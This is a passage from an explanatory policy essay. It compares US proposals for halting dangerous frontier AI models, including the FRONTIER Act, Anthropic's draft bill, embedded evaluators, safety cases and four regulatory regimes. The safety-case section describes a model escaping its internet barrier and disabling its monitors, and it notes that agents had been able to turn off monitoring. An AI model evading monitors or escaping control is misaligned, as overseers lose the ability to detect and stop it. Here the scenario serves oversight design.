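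The company can ask for a hearing within ten days of a provisional order, and the secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. He has to show that adequate evidence supports the order, but he can choose the officer who conducts the hearing. Until a final order replaces the provisional one, courts can hear only constitutional claims against it. The June suspension of Fable lasted 18 days, so a similar stop under this bill could begin and end without an ordinary court case. The company can challenge a final order as arbitrary in the federal district court in Washington, and then appeal.

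The penalties for violating an order are much larger than those for missing paperwork. Fines can reach $10 million per violation per day. In the earlier invented example, early release was worth $1 billion over three months. The fine for a single violation lasting 90 days would be at most $900 million, so it might not deter the company on its own. The bill also provides for up to ten years in prison for wilful violations, which would presumably deter executives more.

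These safeguards mostly protect developers from wrongful action by the secretary, and the public has little protection if he wrongly fails to act. He must send Congress a copy of every order within three days, but he doesn't have to explain why he ignored a verifier's warning. State attorneys general who sign up would receive the warning, and that might embarrass him into acting. The decision to stop a model is independent of the developer but not of the White House, because the president can dismiss the secretary.

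The meaning of "imminent" may decide many cases. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A secretary could argue that a risk is present as soon as a dangerous model is available, even if any attack is months away. A developer would reply that the word would then add nothing, because every catastrophic risk would be imminent. The developer probably has the better argument, and Fathom evidently reads the bill the same way.

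The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent a repeat of the June directive if the government gave that reason, but perhaps not if it gave another, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

In return for these federal powers, states could no longer impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. Trahan's office says this targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still enforce general laws, so a public nuisance case like California's against OpenAI could probably continue.

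Trahan has since moved away from part of that bargain. Lau and colleagues cite a November Politico report that she was reworking the bill to override only less strict state laws. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Her party won majorities in both chambers in November, so she may need fewer Republican votes in the House from January. The reported changes did not include a power to stop a model before the risk is imminent.

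### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* gives the main terms. Developers would have to test their models, disclose the results and pay outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. The payment couldn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

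The Commerce Department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. No other federal department or official could suspend it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the judge could act only on a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

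| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | The developer, within federal minimum requirements | The developer, with very little federal rulemaking |
| Who checks | An annual auditor and, for the largest developers, a licensed verifier | A registered evaluator |
| Who can stop a model | The secretary of commerce | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
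| On what finding | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk from one of three causes |
| Who reviews the stop | The secretary after a hearing, then the courts | Presumably a higher court |

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) criticises the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and notes that the draft omits harms such as fraud. The FRONTIER Act uses the same thresholds, so they don't explain the difference between the two bills. The Act's list of causes is longer and includes chemical and nuclear weapons. It also covers theft by deception if a model commits it without meaningful human oversight, but only on a catastrophic scale.

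Bullock called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and credited the company with proposing more than its competitors had. But he judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly on rulemaking and emergency shutdown. He also objected to letting evaluators work without a government licence, because they would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least troublesome audits. He preferred Anthropic's draft for specifying that auditors work on a continuing basis and for giving them better access to information. His comments appear at length in the newsletter thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

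Nathan Calvin, who also works on AI legislation, was harsher. He said the department would have to show in detail that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to consider how a stop would harm the developer. The draft didn't tell the judge to weigh anything against that harm. Calvin thought this might make a court order harder to get than it is under existing law.

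One clear advantage of requiring a judge's approval is that the president can dismiss the secretary of commerce but not a federal judge, so a judge is better placed to refuse an order that punishes a company for political reasons. Anthropic has grounds to worry about such orders, because the administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its best models in June. Bullock accepts that someone who takes safety seriously might want weaker emergency powers if they distrusted the president.

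But the judge can't start a case, so her independence makes no difference if the department doesn't ask for a stop. A law meant to guard equally against both mistakes would let someone else bring the matter to court. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 has a provision of this kind. The secretary of labor can ask a judge to stop work that puts employees in imminent danger, and if he arbitrarily fails to do so, an endangered employee can sue to make him ask.

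Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, compared the draft bill's procedure to the handling of urgent occupational and chemical risks. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, reprints his reply and disputes the comparison because mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. The post argues that the government should stop the model first and argue afterwards. Cimino agreed that the bar for using the power mustn't be so high that nobody ever uses it, and said Anthropic would keep working on the text. He added that the draft would let a court halt internal use as well as public release, and would not replace export controls.

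The draft is also narrower than one of the options Anthropic itself had suggested in June. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) listed several ways to block unsafe models without choosing between them. One would let an agency prohibit further releases if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the developer's safeguards. The agency could keep the ban in place until the developer fixed the problem, and it wouldn't have to show that the harm was imminent. That option would cover many cases that the October draft leaves to the developer.

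The June document also said Congress shouldn't override state laws unless federal law was at least as strong as the strongest measures it proposed. The draft would override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting without meeting that condition. Calvin read one provision as an attempt to stop states from enforcing court orders that suspend a model. Such orders are a real possibility because, as thezvi reports, eight states suing OpenAI have asked for a halt to its testing of advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. Cimino said Anthropic would revise this part of the draft to make clearer that states keep a role.

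Neither text is likely to be the last. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic risk too, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

### Evaluators who stay in the building

An auditor who comes once a year will, on average, arrive six months after a problem starts. Embedded evaluators work inside the company continuously, so they can watch training and testing as they happen. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit such evaluators. Bullock expects bills on embedded auditors in the coming months and expects the bills to be more ambitious than Anthropic's draft.

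The nuclear industry has long used a similar arrangement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at power plants, where they can enter the control room and talk to operators without an appointment. It limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant, because people who share a workplace for years may stop questioning each other.

The Hugging Face attack shows what an embedded evaluator might add. OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue after the alarm in June. An embedded evaluator could have questioned that decision the same day, whereas a visiting auditor would have learned of it months later, if at all. But the embedded evaluator might have misread the alarm as the staff did.

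She would also have needed someone to report to. An evaluator admitted under a voluntary promise can see a great deal but can't stop anything, and the company can end the arrangement. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier who found an imminent risk could go to the secretary. She could report a less urgent danger to the under secretary, who might have no power to act on it. thezvi points out that the evaluator may be the government's only source of information from inside the company. In that case, an official deciding whether to issue an emergency order depends heavily on someone the developer hired.

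### A safety case before training

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that safety cases should come before frontier training runs. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough in particular circumstances. Its author breaks a main claim into smaller claims and supports each one. A developer might claim that a training run won't harm anyone outside the company because the model can't reach the internet, monitors would catch it if it did, and staff could then shut it down within minutes. The evidence might include attempted break-ins by security experts and practice shutdowns.

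Breaking the argument down makes it easier to find the weak point. Suppose the barrier to the internet fails in one run out of ten, and the monitors miss one escape out of ten. If the two failures are unrelated, a model escapes unnoticed in 1% of runs. But a model that can get past the barrier may also know how to switch off the monitors. If it always switches them off, the figure is 10%. A reviewer who knew that OpenAI's agents had been able to turn off monitoring would first ask whether the two failures are related.

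Safety cases are familiar in other dangerous industries. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required operators of offshore installations to submit safety cases to a regulator for acceptance. Safety cases have not always worked well. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case was full of errors, partly because the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

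OpenAI's idea would therefore be a demanding procedural rule if the developer judges its own safety case, and approval regulation if an outside body has to accept the case before training starts. That body would have a harder task than an offshore regulator, who can inspect the platform, because there is no model to test before a training run. The safety case would have to rest mainly on the company's security and on forecasts of what the model will be able to do.

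### One flagged model under four regimes

Suppose a very large developer plans to launch a model in two weeks. Its own test indicates that the model may be able to give expert help with a biological weapon. As in the earlier example of an imperfect test, the result leaves a 30% chance that the model is dangerous. Nobody knows of any group trying to use it, so no harm is imminent.

Under procedural rules alone, such as SB 53, the developer decides whether to release a model, and the model goes on sale unless someone intervenes. If the developer's own framework forbids the release, the developer can change the framework first, and the public may not learn of the model's test results until launch day.

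Under approval regulation along the lines of *Certified Safe*, the model can't be sold or used internally until the regulator approves it, so the regulator doesn't have to hurry to protect the public. But there is a 70% chance that the model is safe and people are going without it unnecessarily.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an outsider would probably find out. The verifier has access to the test results and would probably conclude that its last favourable report no longer holds. It would have seven days to tell the developer and the under secretary. The developer would have another seven to reply, and the verifier seven more to judge the reply. The developer could launch on day 14, before the verifier's opinion is due.

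The release might fail the bill's standard. If the model would bring $10 billion in benefits when safe, and has a 70% chance of being safe, the expected benefit is $7 billion. The 30% chance that it is dangerous outweighs this if a dangerous model would do more than about $23 billion of damage. The verifier could say so in its report, but the secretary probably couldn't issue an emergency order, because the risk isn't yet imminent. The model would then go on sale unless the company's framework forbids the release and someone enforces the framework.

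Anthropic's draft leads to the same result with less warning. The evaluator might find the problem at the next periodic review, but the 72-hour duty applies only to an imminent risk. The Commerce Department would have no grounds to ask for a halt, and a judge would have to refuse one.

| Regime | Who acts | How fast | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural rules only | The developer decides and publishes a summary | By launch day | The model goes on sale |
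| Approval regulation | The regulator approves, refuses or asks for more evidence | The model is on hold from the start | The model stays off the market |
| FRONTIER Act | The verifier warns the developer and the under secretary | Warning within 7 days of the verifier's finding; opinion on the reply up to 14 days later | The model goes on sale |
| Anthropic's draft | The evaluator assesses the model, but a judge can't yet halt it | At the next periodic evaluation | The model goes on sale |

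The value of holding such models depends on how often a later stop would come in time. Of ten models with the same test result, about three would be dangerous. Suppose approval regulation delays all ten, and each delay to a safe model costs the public $1 billion, or $7 billion in total. Suppose also that under an emergency power all ten would go on sale, and two of the three dangerous ones would be stopped before they did harm. The emergency power is then better only if the third dangerous model does less than $7 billion of damage.

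The two bills become much more useful once harm is imminent. Under the FRONTIER Act, if the verifier learned three weeks after launch that a group was using the model to prepare an attack, it would have 72 hours to tell the secretary. He could order a stop the same day, without hearing the company first. Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would also have 72 hours, starting when the assessment was complete, and the department would then have to persuade a judge to order a stop.

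Both procedures assume the developer can still switch the model off. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. The orders would not cover a stranger who had downloaded the weights and was working alone.
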